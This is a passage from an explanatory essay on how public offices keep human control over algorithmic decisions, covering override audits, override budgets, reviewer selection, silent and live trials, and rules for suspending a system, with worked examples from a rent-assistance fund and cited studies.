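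The office would learn most by separating three kinds of reason: the data were wrong, a relevant fact was missing, or the official disagreed with the rule. Lee and colleagues describe the Virginia study by Stevenson and Doleac, in which judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Those judges may have agreed that young people reoffend more often but thought them less to blame. An auditor who looked only at later crimes would call this leniency a mistake, although the legislature should decide whether youth reduces a sentence.

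Audits can also discourage officials from overriding recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess list avoiding an audit as one reason an official might follow a recommendation against her own judgment. If the office audits only overrides, she can avoid audits by never overriding a recommendation.

Auditing only overrides also misses most of the mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and officers override it 30 times, correcting 20 mistakes and creating 10 new ones. An auditor who checks all 30 overrides will find the 10 new mistakes but none of the 80 that officers left uncorrected. If the auditor instead checks 100 of the 1,000 decisions at random, the sample should include about eight of those 80. Officers are then equally likely to be checked whether they follow the output or override it.

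Evidence from real offices is indirect. Workers at the child welfare hotline needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a recommendation, but they still did so more often when the score was wrong. The Canadian visa system keeps a log of overrides, but Das and colleagues note that many of the documents about its safeguards are not public. Neither example compares officials who had to explain themselves with officials who didn't, so neither shows whether requiring an explanation improves decisions.

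### A limited number of overrides

If officials override an algorithm too often, an office could give each of them a fixed number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period, she sees how much good an override would do, and she should use one only if that gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it for later.

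The simplest version has one override and two cases. Suppose that in half of cases the system's output is already best, so an override gains nothing. In the other half, an override gains either 2 or 10 units of welfare, with equal probability. Saving the override for the second case gains (0 + 0 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 3 units on average, so in the first case she should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. If every useful override gained 6 instead, saving the override would still gain 3 on average, so she should use it the first time it would help.

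So officials should save overrides when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and use them early when the gains are similar. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the size of the gains doesn't affect how often a perfectly rational official overrides. If every gain in the example were 100 times larger, the value of waiting would also be 100 times larger, so the official would make the same choices.

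The researchers compared the model with records of caseworkers in St. Louis who placed homeless households in emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing between 2008 and 2014. The caseworkers had no scoring tool and no formal limit on overrides, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with a small decision tree and counted departures from it as overrides. When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if they would usually have given it transitional housing. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

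Both patterns are compatible with people rationing their discretion, but the study acknowledges that staffing and the mix of cases could explain the Monday effect. It doesn't test whether a limit would help, and the design is still a proposal.

A limit would also make corrections depend on the date. In the example, the official leaves a mistake worth 2 uncorrected in the first case but would correct the same mistake in the second, because an unused override is then worthless. Dunne might lose her home because she applied in June instead of December. If an officer handles 200 files a year and the system is wrong in 10% of them, a limit of ten overrides leaves at least half of the 20 mistakes in place. An office could reduce this unfairness by exempting mistakes anyone can verify, such as a mistyped income, and limiting only overrides that depend on judgment.

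The model also assumes that overrides are improvements. Its default helps the household in greatest need, and the official overrides it when another household would benefit more. A council that chose to put need first might see those overrides as violating its policy.

### Override powers for officials with a good record

Most bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm, but a few seemed to do better. A court could let only those few override it. This is still a proposal, and the main difficulty is identifying those judges.

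Suppose 50 officers each override the algorithm 20 times, and each override has an even chance of being right. Six or seven officers can be expected to get at least 13 right, a success rate of 65% or more. An office that gave those officers override powers on the basis of these results would be rewarding luck. Even after 100 overrides, an officer who got 55 right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 45% to 65%. Narrowing that range to five points on either side would take nearly 400 overrides.

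The office may not be able to count the successes, because it can't know whether a tenant who got a grant would have lost her home without it. The fund could test officers on old applications from a year in which it paid no grants, because it would know what happened to those tenants. But officers can't telephone the tenants in old files, so the test might leave out the part of the job they do best.

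If an office did find reviewers who are more accurate than its system, it should send every doubtful case to them. Otherwise, an applicant's chance of a correction would depend on whether her file happened to reach one of them. The office would also have to keep testing them, since a reviewer who does well with 20 difficult files a week may do badly with 200.

### Control over the system instead of the case

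People can also exercise authority before any case arrives, by choosing the target variable and the threshold and approving the system, and they can suspend it if it goes wrong. Officers might then have no power over individual outputs, but the decisions would still carry out a policy that people had chosen.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review its rules, including those that come from machine learning, before the system uses them. The system can't adopt new rules on its own. When outside reviewers suggested trying more complex models, the department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain, choosing transparency over a possible gain in accuracy. An officer deciding a single visa application could not have made that choice.

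Technical staff or software can prepare such choices. Caputo suggests that an AI could propose the risk level at which an AI company should test its systems more thoroughly, while an accountable person decides whether to accept it. In the rent fund, analysts could show councillors who would gain and who would lose at several cut-offs, and the councillors could vote on one.

This kind of control can't correct a mistake in one person's case. Suppose Dunne's landlord has applied for an eviction order, which her form doesn't record, and another tenant with an identical form has a landlord who is willing to wait. The system gives both tenants 0.31, so any cut-off treats them the same. A cut-off of 0.35 refuses both, and a cut-off of 0.30 grants money to both, along with everyone else who scores between 0.30 and 0.35. The council could add a question about landlords to next year's form, but Dunne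 needs the money before then, so only someone who can change her result can help her.

### Earning authority and losing it

Before giving a system any authority, an office can test it by running it on every new case without showing officials the output, so that they decide as before. The office chooses the target, the cut-off and the required accuracy in advance, so that it can't adjust them to suit the results. Later, it compares the outputs and the officials' decisions with what happened. The office still faces the selective labels problem, because it can't observe what would have happened to a person under a different decision.

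A silent trial can justify making an algorithm's decisions binding in some cases but not others. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a mathematical method that uses experts' evaluations to automate as many answers as possible while controlling the error rate among those released without further review. If experts check 30 randomly chosen outputs and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, but if they check 300 and find none, they can be about 95% confident that it is below 1%.

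A live trial can show how officials behave once they see the output, which a silent trial can't, but its design may influence the result. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wanted to treat defendants consistently might have ignored the score even when it was shown, and the trial would have underestimated the score's effect in a court that used it routinely. Raji and Liu's models also suggest that officials may follow a system less if they see it make mistakes, or if it flags more people than they can deal with. An office should therefore test the system at the threshold and workload it plans to use.

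A public body can also extend the system's authority in stages. The MASAI researchers planned to carry out a safety analysis before the full results were in. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the researchers had evidence that the new method was not missing more cancers.

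Passing a test once shouldn't give a system permanent authority, because the people it assesses and the way it works can both change. IRCC keeps checking its system by having officers fully review a share of the applications selected for automatic approval. Outside reviewers also endorsed retraining the visa models every three months. But a retrained model may give different results for the same people even if it is equally accurate on average, as the two admissions models in the study by Lee and colleagues did. An office should test each new version before giving it the same authority as the old one.

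A rule for withdrawing authority works best if the office sets it in advance. Suppose the rent fund checks 200 automatic approvals every month and suspends the system if it finds ten or more mistakes. If the true error rate is 2%, chance will cause a suspension in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate rises to 10%, the fund will almost certainly suspend the system in the first month.

The reviewers also need retesting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who count the same information twice, once in their own opinion and again in the AI's advice. In the model, a good enough AI does better alone than with such a person. If a new version of the system were right in 80 of the 100 referred cases, reviewers who were right in 75 would start to lower accuracy. The council could then train them to look for facts that the system lacks, or stop referring those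 cases.

Suspending the system is a real option only if the office can work without it. If the council has dismissed the officers who used to decide applications, switching off a faulty system would also stop the grants.
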